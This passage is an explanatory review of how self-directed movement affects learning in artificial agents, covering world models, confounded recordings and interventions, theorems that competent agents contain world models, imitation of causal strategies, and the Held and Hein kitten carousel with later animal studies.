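# Self-directed movement in artificial agents: what acting adds to learning, agency and risk

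## What it means for an agent to move itself

Self-directed movement is movement that an artificial agent selects by its own decision rule, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it turns away from a wall. A security camera bolted to a ceiling does not move itself, and neither does a robot that a person steers by remote control. Researchers in robotics and machine learning study self-directed movement mainly to learn whether a machine that acts for itself learns things about the world that a machine trained on recordings misses. They draw a good deal on experiments with animals. The answer matters because internet video is plentiful, while a robot's own trials are slow, wear out parts and sometimes break things. The subject also bears on whether acting makes a machine more of an agent, and on the hazards of a machine that learns by trying things out.

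### Agents, policies and world models

In this literature, an agent is a system that receives observations and selects actions that affect what happens next. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat.

Take a wheeled robot with a camera in a flat. At each moment $t$ the flat is in some state $s_t$, which includes the position of every chair and of the robot itself. The robot has no direct access to that state. It gets an observation $o_t$, here a camera image, which leaves out whatever lies behind the sofa. It sends a command $a_t$ to its wheels, the state changes, and a new image arrives. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the record of this exchange as a history,

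$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and defines a policy as a rule that turns the history and the current task $g$ into probabilities for the next action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. More loosely, the policy is how the agent picks an action from what it has observed.

"World model" is a vaguer term. As Zhu notes, people apply it to video generators, to learned simulators and to systems that predict observations and actions together. For questions about movement the useful sense is narrow: a learned predictor of what happens next, given the present state and an action. A predictor of the next video frame does something else. It estimates

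$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t),$$

with no action in it, whereas a predictor of the result of an action estimates

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the robot stands at the end of the hall, with the kitchen to the left and the bedroom to the right, and suppose that whoever drove it during filming turned left seven times out of ten. A frame predictor trained on the footage will give the kitchen a probability of 0.7 and the bedroom 0.3. As a forecast of the footage this is correct. It is no help to a robot that has to decide which way to turn, because nothing in it ties the left command to the kitchen. The reason is visible once the prediction is written as a sum over the possible commands:

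$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid o_{\le t})\, p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a).$$

The first factor describes the driver's habits and the second describes how the view changes with each command. The frame predictor learns only the total, so a new driver with different habits would change its forecasts even if the surroundings stayed the same. Zhu likewise notes that such predictors average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning. Zhu adds that they still carry knowledge of how the world evolves, and that a model that takes actions as input may then need fewer labelled examples.

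An inverse dynamics model can partly make up for the commands missing from a video. It takes two successive observations and infers the action that led from one to the other. It needs some recordings with real commands to learn from, and it has trouble when several commands lead to the same view or when no command could produce the predicted view.

### Four levels of experience

The robot in the flat could gain its experience in any of four ways, which differ in how much the robot controls its data.

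1. Watching video. The robot sits on its charger while its computer works through hours of phone footage of the flat. It can learn how the rooms join up, that doors swing and that cups fall. The footage contains no wheel commands.
2. Watching with the commands recorded. Someone drives the robot around with a joystick, which roboticists call teleoperation, and a log stores each command beside the image that followed. From such action-labelled data the robot can learn to predict the results of commands, or simply to imitate the driver. If the driver never reversed into the curtain, the log holds nothing on what happens then.
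3. Choosing its own actions. The robot's policy issues the commands. When it misjudges a doorway and scrapes the frame, the scrape goes into its data, and the data keep following whatever mistakes it currently makes.
4. Choosing actions in order to learn. The robot goes back to the curtain because its predictions were worst there.

A higher number doesn't guarantee better data. For example, a log of a careful driver steering the robot may well cover the flat more fully than a week of the robot's own clumsy exploration.

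Much of today's robot training data sits at the second level. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, compare a teleoperated robot to the passive kitten in a 1963 experiment, which rode in a carriage that another kitten moved by walking. They note that the robot, unlike the kitten, can log the motor commands, provided the operator drives through the robot's own controls. They add that the skill will not transfer if the operator watches from across the room while the robot has only its onboard camera, because the operator is then reacting to things the robot cannot see. They conclude that a robot that can't sample actions and consequences for itself will learn inefficiently. They argue for this from principles of embodiment and the kitten result, and report no new experiment measuring the loss of efficiency.

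A more precise worry about the second level is Zhu's point that an imitating policy trains on histories its demonstrators produced but runs on histories it produces itself. If the robot drifts a few centimetres towards the door frame, its camera shows a view the driver never had, so its next command is a little worse, and the errors compound. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. A robot that chooses its own actions during training collects examples of these off-course views.

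Passive learning means learning from data whose collection the learner did not influence, so it covers the first two levels. Active learning, broadly defined, covers the other two. *Active Learning in Robotics* (Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey, 2021) uses a narrower definition, which requires actions that serve a learning objective. Under this definition, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, is active when the agent makes decisions in order to gather data, but not when its exploration is just naively randomised experience in a simulator. A robot that jitters its wheels at random is therefore not learning actively, even though it generates its own data.

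The theory of active learning began with learners that had no bodies. In the computer-science version, the learner is an algorithm that queries an "oracle", and its queries do not change the environment. Taylor and colleagues report that such learners can almost always match a passive one with exponentially fewer samples. They warn that the setting fits robots badly, since a robot's action can change the environment as well as elicit information from it.

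### What the agent moves

"Movement" covers several things, and results about one need not carry over to another.

An agent can move a sensor to perceive better, which Ruzena Bajcsy, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the standard name active perception. *Active perception* (Bajcsy, 1988) defines it as "a study of Modeling and Control strategies for perception". In her everyday examples, pupils adjust to the light, eyes converge, and people shift their heads to get a better view. "We do not just see, we look," Bajcsy wrote. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989), "active" describes an ordinary receiving sensor whose settings the system changes on purpose, with each change depending on how the system has interpreted the data so far. Engineers use the word differently when they call a radar an active sensor, because they mean that it emits a signal.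 Active perception also differs from active learning, since a robot that looks behind the sofa for a cup finds out about the present scene but may not get better at finding cups.

An agent can also move its whole body. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera that a mainframe computer drove by remote control, alternated between moving its camera and moving its body. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how, at every stop, the Cart slid its camera along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures 6.5 centimetres apart. Near objects shift more from picture to picture than far ones, so the program could work out distances by comparing all 36 pairs of images. The Cart then rolled forward about a metre and repeated the process. A 20-metre course took about five hours. The Cart responded to drive commands imprecisely, so the program had to use the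 apparent shift of surrounding objects to infer how far the Cart had moved. Action-labelled data can have the same problem, because a log of commands records what the controller sent, which may differ slightly from what the wheels did.

An agent can learn things by moving objects that it could not learn from any viewpoint. Bajcsy asked how a machine could tell whether two objects in a heap on a table can be separated. She argued that vision alone cannot settle this unless there is a visible gap or the machine already knows a lot about the objects. Otherwise, the machine has to push or pull them. She therefore distinguished sensing actions from manipulatory actions, which she compared to writing on the tape that the machine will read next. Pushing an object changes the heap, perhaps permanently, whereas moving a camera does not.

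Finally, an agent can act without a physical body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argued for "softbots", programs that act in real software environments, such as one that worked in the UNIX operating system. It claimed that this setting raises classical problems, such as planning with incomplete information, without the distraction of robot hardware. Zhu similarly treats digital agents, with their interfaces and tools, as another embodiment that the same mathematics can cover. Trying to delete a file and reading the error message, for example, is an action followed by an observation. The shared mathematics doesn't settle whether findings about physical bodies hold for software, because it describes this loop but not how rich the observations are.

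### Mobility as a basis of intelligence

Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Cart, made the boldest claim for movement. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) drew an analogy with evolution, suggesting that the forces that made mobile animals intelligent "perhaps" mark one route to intelligent machines. Moravec (1984) was more confident in *Robots That Rove*, where he wrote, "Intelligence seems to follow from mobility," and called mobile robots the most likely route to common-sense reasoning and to learning from sensory experience.

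He argued that movement favors intelligence because it exposes an agent to more varied conditions. A fixed arm on an assembly line meets nearly the same conditions all day, so a special gripper and a narrow vision program work better than anything more general. A rover keeps meeting things its builders did not foresee, which narrow methods can't handle. It is also in more danger, since a wrong move can take it over a cliff. For evidence he turned to living organisms. Plants, sponges and clams stay put and show no sign of intelligence. Most molluscs are slow or fixed shellfish, but their fast relatives, octopus and squid, have large brains and good eyes that evolved separately from those of vertebrates. He also cited birds and mammals.

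More recent biology supports the claim of separate origins. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* describes three great branches of animals with bilateral symmetry, each containing one lineage with complex brains, and illustrates them with a bird, a bee and an octopus. But three lineages are a small sample, and an association across them cannot show whether mobility drove brain growth or merely allowed it. By Moravec's own rough figures, sessile animals have about a hundred nerve cells, and slugs and worms about a thousand. Crawling goes with more neurons, but something else has to explain why an octopus has so many more than a worm.

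The argument also doesn't bear directly on what a single agent learns by moving about, though people use it that way. Natural selection works on species over generations, and in the robot version the pressure fell on the programmers. Moravec wrote that a roving robot's varied data "force the development of general techniques", and people did that development, trying out vision methods on the Cart and discarding several.

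Brooks made the emphasis on action a design principle. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that had no central reasoning unit. Many parallel processes each linked perception directly to action, and the robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. His best-known advice, which Hoffmann and Patni quote, was "to use the world as its own model". A robot in a flat, for example, need not remember where the chairs are if it can look. This advice conflicts with the current enthusiasm for world models, since a machine that can look again has less to predict. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) conceded that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but held that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. For instance, a robot cannot find out just by looking what would happen if it pulled the tablecloth.

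### Three claims and the evidence for each

The idea that mobility underlies intelligence bundles together at least three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that movement supplies information that watching lacks. Suppose the hall light always comes on as a robot enters. A motion sensor might switch it on, or the owner might do so just before calling the robot. The video would be the same in both cases. If the robot drives in when nobody has called, it performs an intervention (it sets a variable by its own action instead of only observing its value), and the light should come on only if there is a sensor. A proof can establish when watching cannot settle such cases. Experiments can compare learners trained on equal amounts of video, logs and their own trials. However, a learner that moves usually ends up with different data as well, so if it performs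 better, a learner trained on a recording of the same data might have done just as well.

A stronger claim is that controlling the movement matters even when the data are identical. The natural test is a yoked pair, in which one learner steers and both receive the same data. The kittens were such a pair, although, as Hoffmann and Patni observe, the passive one had no access to the other's motor commands and so lacked information as well as control. With machines, an experimenter can copy the commands across too, but a strict version of the claim then fails as a matter of logic. Two copies of a learning program with the same starting parameters and random numbers will finish identical if they receive the same observations, commands and rewards in the same order, whichever copy issued the commands. Any effect of control in a machine therefore has to come from some difference between the learners.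 For example, the passive learner may be trained on a recording full of the active learner's mistakes when its own policy would have made different ones.

The last claim is that movement produces agency. Under the low-bar definition this is trivially true, because anything that selects actions is already an agent. Testing the claim requires a measure of agency that comes in degrees and doesn't depend on movement. One option is whether a system still reaches its goal after a person blocks the usual route. Another is empowerment, the amount of information a system's actions can carry into its future observations. The test would then have to compare systems that differ only in whether they trained by moving themselves.

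An observer's impressions can't settle whether an agent moves itself, as a thought experiment by Moravec shows. He imagined sending a robot called Uranus to fetch a cup from the third room along a corridor. It misses a door, miscounts, and heads for a stairwell. A background process has been computing the likelihood of a drop nearby, and once that number is high enough, another process takes control and backs the robot away. An onlooker might say that Uranus was determined to go through the door, then got scared and forgot its errand. Moravec thought this language was as justified for the robot as for an octopus. A sceptic could explain the same retreat by pointing to the number crossing its threshold.

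## What a learner can work out only by acting

Arithmetic can partly settle whether movement gives a learner information that watching does not. An invented example with a few probabilities is enough to show the gap between watching and acting, and what can close it.

### A door, a person and an operator

A robot works in a building with a door. Half the time, a person is near the door. The door opens with probability 0.9 when a person is there and 0.1 when nobody is, perhaps because of a draught. The robot's position doesn't affect whether the door opens. An operator who likes to keep the robot near people drives it to the door 90% of the time when a person is there and 10% of the time when nobody is. The recordings show where the robot was and whether the door opened, but not whether a person was there.

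A thousand cases would, on average, give these counts:

| | Robot at the door | Door opened | Robot elsewhere | Door opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Nobody nearby | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 500 | 410 | 500 | 90 |

The recordings contain only the bottom row. In them the door opens 82% of the time with the robot there and 18% of the time without it. A robot that drove to the door in order to get it open would be disappointed. Suppose the robot ignores the operator and goes there on the toss of a coin. A person is then nearby on half of its visits and half of its absences, so it finds the door open with probability

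$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

either way.

Statisticians call the person a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. They write $P(\text{open} \mid \text{robot there}) = 0.82$ for what an observer sees and $P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{robot there})) = 0.5$ for what happens under an intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places these quantities on separate levels of a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The levels are seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining means working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

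More footage would not help distinguish this building from one where people have no effect on the door, but a sensor opens it 82% of the time when the robot is there and 18% when it isn't. Recordings from the two buildings would have the same statistics. If the robot chose at random when to visit, a few dozen visits would usually be enough to tell the buildings apart.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider decision processes in which an unrecorded factor may influence both the action at each step and what follows from it. For any such environment, they show, there is another with the same recorded statistics for every state and action that responds differently once an agent sets the actions itself. One of their examples is a shop whose manager decides each day whether to order stock. In the records, average profit is 0.1 a day whatever the stock level and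 whatever the manager ordered. If an outsider sets the orders, it is 0.82 under one rule and 0.18 under the opposite rule. (The profitable rule is to order when the shop is already full, so the example is not retail advice.)

The recordings still narrow the answer. In the first building, the robot was at the door and the door opened in 41% of all cases. In the half of the cases where the robot was elsewhere, nobody knows whether the door would have opened if the robot had gone to it. The true success rate for going to the door is therefore between 41%, if it would never have opened in those cases, and 91%, if it always would have. That range includes both 50% and 82%, so it doesn't distinguish the two buildings, but it rules out a door that hardly ever opens for the robot.

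Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that data from interventions do not determine what a passive observer would see. A robot that has only visited at random cannot work out the 82%, because that figure depends on the operator's habits. A robot that had watched both the operator and the people could treat the operator's approach to the door as a sign that someone is there.

### When recordings are enough

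The hidden person spoils the recordings, so the obvious repair is to record the person. A learner with the whole table would see that the door opens in 90% of cases with a person and 10% without, wherever the robot is. To get the effect of going to the door, it averages over how often people are there at all. With $x$ for the action, $y$ for the outcome and $z$ for the confounder,

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z),$$

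which gives 0.5 again. This is the backdoor adjustment, and it requires no movement by the learner.

It does require the operator's actions to vary. If the operator had always gone to the door for a person and never otherwise, the table would have two empty cells, and the learner could not use it to work out what happens when the robot goes there alone. The records in a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues have the same gap. Physicians choose between two treatments, called old and new here, for patients whose ages are scaled from 0 to 1. They give the old treatment to everyone aged 0.8 or above and the new one to everyone else. The old treatment cures patients younger than 0.4, while the new one cures only those younger than, say, 0.3. Given to everybody, the old treatment would therefore cure 40% and the new one 30%. In the records, however, the new treatment cures 37.5% of those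 who receive it and the old one cures nobody. Recording the patients' ages would not fix the comparison, because no young patient received the old treatment.

The learner also has to know which variables influence which. Suppose that the operator drives the robot at random and that people come over to see it, so that a person is nearby in 90% of the cases with the robot at the door and 10% of the cases without. Every number in the table stays the same, but now sending the robot raises the chance of an open door from 18% to 82%, because the robot attracts people who open the door. Adjusting for the person would wrongly remove this effect. The direction of influence can't be determined from the three-column data alone, though timestamps would help if they showed whether the person or the robot arrived first.

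No adjustment is needed if the operator's choice doesn't depend on anything else that affects the door. For example, if the operator follows a timetable unrelated to when people come and go, a simple average of the recordings gives the right answer.

So the robot doesn't have to move itself to learn what its movements cause. If an operator chooses its movements by tossing a coin, the recordings are as good as if the robot had tossed the coin itself. Moving itself doesn't automatically protect a robot either, since one whose policy steers it toward people will log the same 82% and 18%. But a robot that moves itself has an advantage over a learner with someone else's footage. Its policy picks each action based on a history that the robot can store, so everything that influenced the action is in its records, and it can adjust for all of it as long as its actions vary enough. The operator whom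 Hoffmann and Patni warned about, who watches from across the room, reacts to things that never enter the log, and any of them could be a hidden confounder.

### What a competent agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals contains a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices.

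They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and from any state some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy, so it always takes the same action for the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

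Competence is relative to the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth $n$, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ must succeed with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest that any policy could reach. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state, and $\hat p$ the estimate that an outsider extracts from the policy. Their first theorem bounds the error:

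$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with failure rate 0.1, the error bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent with failure rate 0.9 would need to handle goals of depth 901 for the same bound of 0.07. For rare events, the bound is large relative to the probability. If a transition has probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, so a competent agent might treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

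In the proof, the outsider offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes, and the robot can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can beep first, and then the door must open on at most $k$ of the next ten pushes, or it can flash a lamp first, and then the door must open on more than $k$. The outsider repeats the offer for each $k$ from 0 to 10 and sees only the robot's first action, not the pushes. An optimal robot flashes for every $k$ up to 6 and beeps from 7 onwards, because 7 is the median number of openings. The outsider divides 7 by 10 to get the door's 0.7 chance of opening.

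The switch gives a less precise estimate when the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.5, the change from flashing to beeping could come at 6, 7 or 8. More pushes make the estimate more precise, which is why depth appears in the bound. Each push takes two steps of the goal and the opening signal takes one, so a goal of depth 11 allows five pushes and a goal of depth 101 allows fifty.

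The second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. The agent can pick the best next action if it has learned that pushing works more often than pulling, whether pushing works 90% of the time or 20%.

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model, and conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. That seems right for the agents they define. Looking again helps a robot find its way back to the door for another push, but it can't help the robot choose between beeping and flashing, because it makes that choice before any push. Brooks's robots, which linked perception directly to action, were arguably closer to the short-sighted agents of the second theorem, and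 his advice still holds for those agents.

The theorem shows that the policy "contains" a model in the sense that it encodes the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. The extracted model also leaves some causal questions open. If a state includes two variables, such as a lit lamp and a warm room, the transition probabilities may not determine which one causes the other. An agent can achieve all its goals without knowing this, but according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, it would need such causal knowledge to adapt to a wide range of changed environments.

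### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

Real robots rarely observe the full state, and many learning methods produce policies that choose actions partly at random. Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to such cases.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose randomly if the failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between beeping and flashing always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, so at a failure rate of 0.5 it would pass the test without revealing anything. The error bound is looser. With the same transition probability of 0.5 and failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101 and about 0.59 at depth 11. The bound at depth 11 is no constraint, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5.

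Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Instead of counting openings, the outsider can have the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 0.5, the error then shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original bound.

Cifuentes extends the result to partial observability, proving that the bound still holds when the agent sees only noisy observations, or even the same observation in every state. Because the goals have no deadline, a blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. Only the first decision, the choice of bet, requires any knowledge. This requires the goals to refer to the true state of the world, and the robot may achieve one without being able to detect it. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred to observations instead, the blindfolded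 robot could be optimal and know nothing about the door. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Both changes would make the setting more realistic for a physical robot.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids the problem by defining bets over future observations. He also requires only that the agent do well on average over the bets in the test, rather than on every goal. A bet on whether something will happen shows which outcome the agent's policy favours. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets of this kind can leave the probabilities undetermined, since the best bet is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. If the agent must instead choose between a bet on the event and each of a series of lotteries with known odds, its choices reveal the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error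 is at most 0.05.

Partial observability also creates a need for memory. A camera image of a closed door may look the same whether or not someone has just walked behind it, yet the two histories can call for opposite, confident bets. Nayebi proves that an agent that treats such histories as the same must lose on at least one of those bets. The proof covers only distinctions that the bets test, so an agent need not remember anything that never affects a bet.

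Even a perfect model of interventions does not reach Pearl's level of imagining. Suppose a door opens half the time whether or not the robot visits. The robot might have no effect on it, or each visit might reverse what would otherwise have happened, so that the door opens only if it would have stayed shut without the visit. Trials would show the same 50% rate in both cases. Nayebi proves that, in general, knowing the exact effects of every action does not answer such questions, so even unlimited movement would not settle whether this particular door would have opened without the visit.

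### Where the model comes from

None of these theorems concerns how an agent got its model. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent "must have learned" one, but their proof applies whatever the agent's training, even to a planner whose programmer had typed in the transition probabilities. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that the agent learned by moving itself.

The paper's experiment trained an agent on trajectories from a random policy, so the agent did not choose the actions it learned from. The environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions. Longer trajectories made the agent competent at deeper goals, but it still failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the extracted model was low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. Passive learning worked here because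 the agent saw the full state and the actions in the data were random, so no hidden factor influenced both the actions and their outcomes.

The theorem shows a limit of passive learning when there is a hidden confounder. The two buildings produce identical recordings, but when the robot goes to the door by its own choice, the door opens 50% of the time in one building and 82% in the other. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, a competent agent's choices would reveal this percentage to within about 7 percentage points. An agent trained only on the recordings has no basis for behaving differently in the two buildings, so it must fall short of that level of competence in at least one of them.

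The proof depends on the agent's first action, taken before it has tried the door, so an agent with time for a few test visits could do well in both buildings. It would need a strategy for experimenting, which it might be able to learn from recordings.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their argument begins with a hypothetical expert that faces many systems of linked variables. In each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn to see what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner can copy the first step because it is a fixed routine, and carrying it out on an unfamiliar system gives the learner the information it needs about that system. An experiment is needed to find out whether a learner trained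 by imitation will correctly use results unlike any in its training data.

Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to predict the actions of an optimal expert. In their simplest setting, each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causal links. The agent had five steps in which to intervene and then had to make one variable as large as possible. They supplied so many recorded episodes that the agent never saw one twice, and in all of them D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. They then let the agent act for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D.

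The agent came close to the best possible reward. This alone is weak evidence, because crude strategies also do fairly well, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the target. Lampinen and colleagues therefore compared the agent's choices with those of the expert, two such shortcuts and two strategies based on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of any other strategy. In a follow-up, they found that the agent needed to intervene during the test and that observing the new system was not enough.

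A second version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The expert experimented only on those five. When the cue marked a combination that had never appeared in training, the agent quickly learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and leave the others alone. It had learned to adapt its experiments to the cue rather than follow a fixed routine.

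Lampinen and colleagues then moved to a small visual world of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode the agent got a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it was not told which feature. During the experimental trials it had a "magic wand" that could change an object's features, so it could make one object a unique shape, pick it up and see whether a reward followed. In the final trial it had no wand. The imitating agents handled new combinations of features and a harder arrangement of objects than any in their training data. During training they also had to predict short English explanations of what each experiment had shown. Without these explanations they learned and generalised less readily.

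Explanations also helped with confounded data. In another set of episodes, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not learn from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three features, and those given explanations about texture or colour chose by that feature. The explanations provided information missing from the rewards, much as knowing which way the influences run would in the door example.

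The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. (Many deployed models are also fine-tuned through interaction, which would have made the result harder to interpret.) Its prompt contained four worked episodes of the same game in words, and only two of the three features mattered in them. The model could then solve episodes in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from three prompts per condition, which Lampinen and colleagues had selected for good performance on the two familiar features.

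Lampinen and colleagues use these results to answer Pearl's claim that systems trained on observed data are stuck at the level of association. They reply that a passive learner's data may contain other people's interventions, just as the data in a scientific paper remain experimental for someone who only reads it. This reply is fair, but it doesn't affect the proofs about confounded recordings. Somebody had to intervene to produce the training data, and the agent had to intervene again in the test. The experiments show that the learner need not act while it is learning the strategy, but they don't show that imitation is as good as learning by acting. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust strategies, and their main experiments trained no agent on its own trials for comparison. The systems in the experiments were also much smaller than an everyday setting such as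 a kitchen.

The expert's actions in these recordings also depended on things the learner could see. The operator at the door is harder to learn from. Suppose a robot has learned from the operator's recordings, with notes added afterwards on whether a person was there. When it finds itself at the door, it will predict a person with probability 0.9, because in its data the robot was there mostly when a person was. But if it went there because of its own coin toss, the true probability is 0.5, and the robot has mistakenly treated its own action as evidence of a person. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a theoretical analysis by Ortega and others, who conclude that demonstrations alone do not in general let an agent imitate an expert when hidden information of this kind is involved. Their remedy requires live access to the expert.

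Later work has looked for other remedies. Bareinboim and colleagues use a diagram of causal influences to state exactly when plain imitation can match an expert despite hidden factors. They also describe methods that start from possibly confounded recordings and refine the result with the agent's own trials. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) deals with robots that learn by imitation and come to rely on parts of the camera image that had no influence on the demonstrator's actions. The method trains one policy under many random masks, each switching off some image features. It then intervenes on the trained policy's inputs to find the mask that should perform best. These interventions set variables inside the robot. They concern which features should guide its actions and cannot establish what those actions do to the door.

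## Animals and infants that move themselves or are moved

Most discussions of movement and learning still start with a 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked and another rode. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein built a carousel for the experiment to find out whether a young animal has to move itself to learn to use its eyes, or only needs to see the changing views that movement produces.

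### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens and kept eight pairs in darkness from birth until the active member was strong enough to pull the other, at 8 to 12 weeks. From then on, each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. The active kitten wore a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, and the passive kitten sat in a small gondola at the other end. When the active kitten walked or turned, the gondola moved in the same way. The passive kitten could turn its head, but moving its legs did not move the gondola. Between sessions the kittens lived in the dark with their mothers and littermates, so the passive ones could walk about but not see.

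A kitten that sees a surface coming normally stretches out its front paws. Held and Hein therefore lowered the kittens towards a surface after each session, and once the active kitten put out its paws, they moved the pair on to the visual cliff. Most pairs got there in under two weeks. (Some later accounts give eight weeks on the carousel, perhaps through confusion with the kittens' age at the start.)

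The visual cliff is a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly under one half and far below the other, so that the second half looks like a drop. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often. The passive kittens also failed to put out their paws for an approaching surface. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed a moving hand, so they were not blind.

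Held and Hein then let the eight passive kittens run about in a lit room for 48 hours. Afterwards all eight put out their paws and avoided the deep side. This quick recovery suggests that the carousel had delayed a skill that was nearly ready. Other kittens have caught up about as fast on some tasks. MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, kept kittens in total darkness for six weeks. Within a day of first seeing light, the kittens followed moving targets and even struck at them, but their spatial vision took about three months to develop.

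### Were the passive kittens just bored?

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the carousel result. Richard Walk, who had devised the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention to what they rode past. He had discussed the subject in *Attentional factors in depth perception* (1979), and in 1988 he and his colleagues tested the idea. Some kittens watched toy cars race round a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when the kitten lifted its head and closed a switch. Both groups later distinguished the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens with a similar amount of light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

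The kittens shown toy cars learned to avoid the drop without walking or steering anything, which is a serious problem for Held and Hein's account. Self-propelled walking can't be necessary for this skill, although attention may not be the whole explanation, since the cars also gave the kittens more motion to look at. Walk said that movement mainly directs attention and that "the motor activity itself seems to contribute little" (quoted in Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013, *The role of locomotion in psychological development*).

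A 1970 experiment by Hein, Held and a colleague is harder to explain this way. They let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the paw and cliff tests with the eye that had been open during walking and failed with the other. A kitten that was generally timid or inattentive would have failed with both. Walk could still reply that the kittens were less attentive during the rides, when they could see only with the eye they later failed with.

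In the same series, kittens that had first ridden passively needed more hours of active movement to learn to put out their paws than kittens that had always moved themselves. Riding may have done some harm, perhaps because the view changed independently of the kitten's own steps.

Some deficits are also narrow, which counts against a pure attention account. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (Widmer, O'Toole and Keller, 2022) describes an older experiment with kittens that grew up in neck collars. The collar stopped a kitten from seeing its paws move independently, though it could see the effect of extending them while standing. These kittens stretched out their paws normally towards an approaching surface but couldn't aim a reach. Lack of interest in the surroundings should have damaged both skills. Hein also reported that visually guided reaching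 cannot develop before visually guided walking, so missing practice at one skill can block another.

Before his work with kittens, Held experimented on human adults in prism goggles, which shift the view sideways and make people miss what they reach for. People adapted if they moved themselves, but adapted little or not at all if an experimenter moved their hand or pushed them in a wheelchair. In 1964 he and Herbert Mikaelian found that people who drove the wheelchair themselves still didn't adapt, although they controlled where they went. This suggested that adaptation required practice at the particular movement, in this case walking. But several laboratories then found as much adaptation with passive movement as with active, and a few found it with no movement at all. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that moving oneself helps adaptation but isn't necessary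 for it.

### Mice whose running does not move the picture

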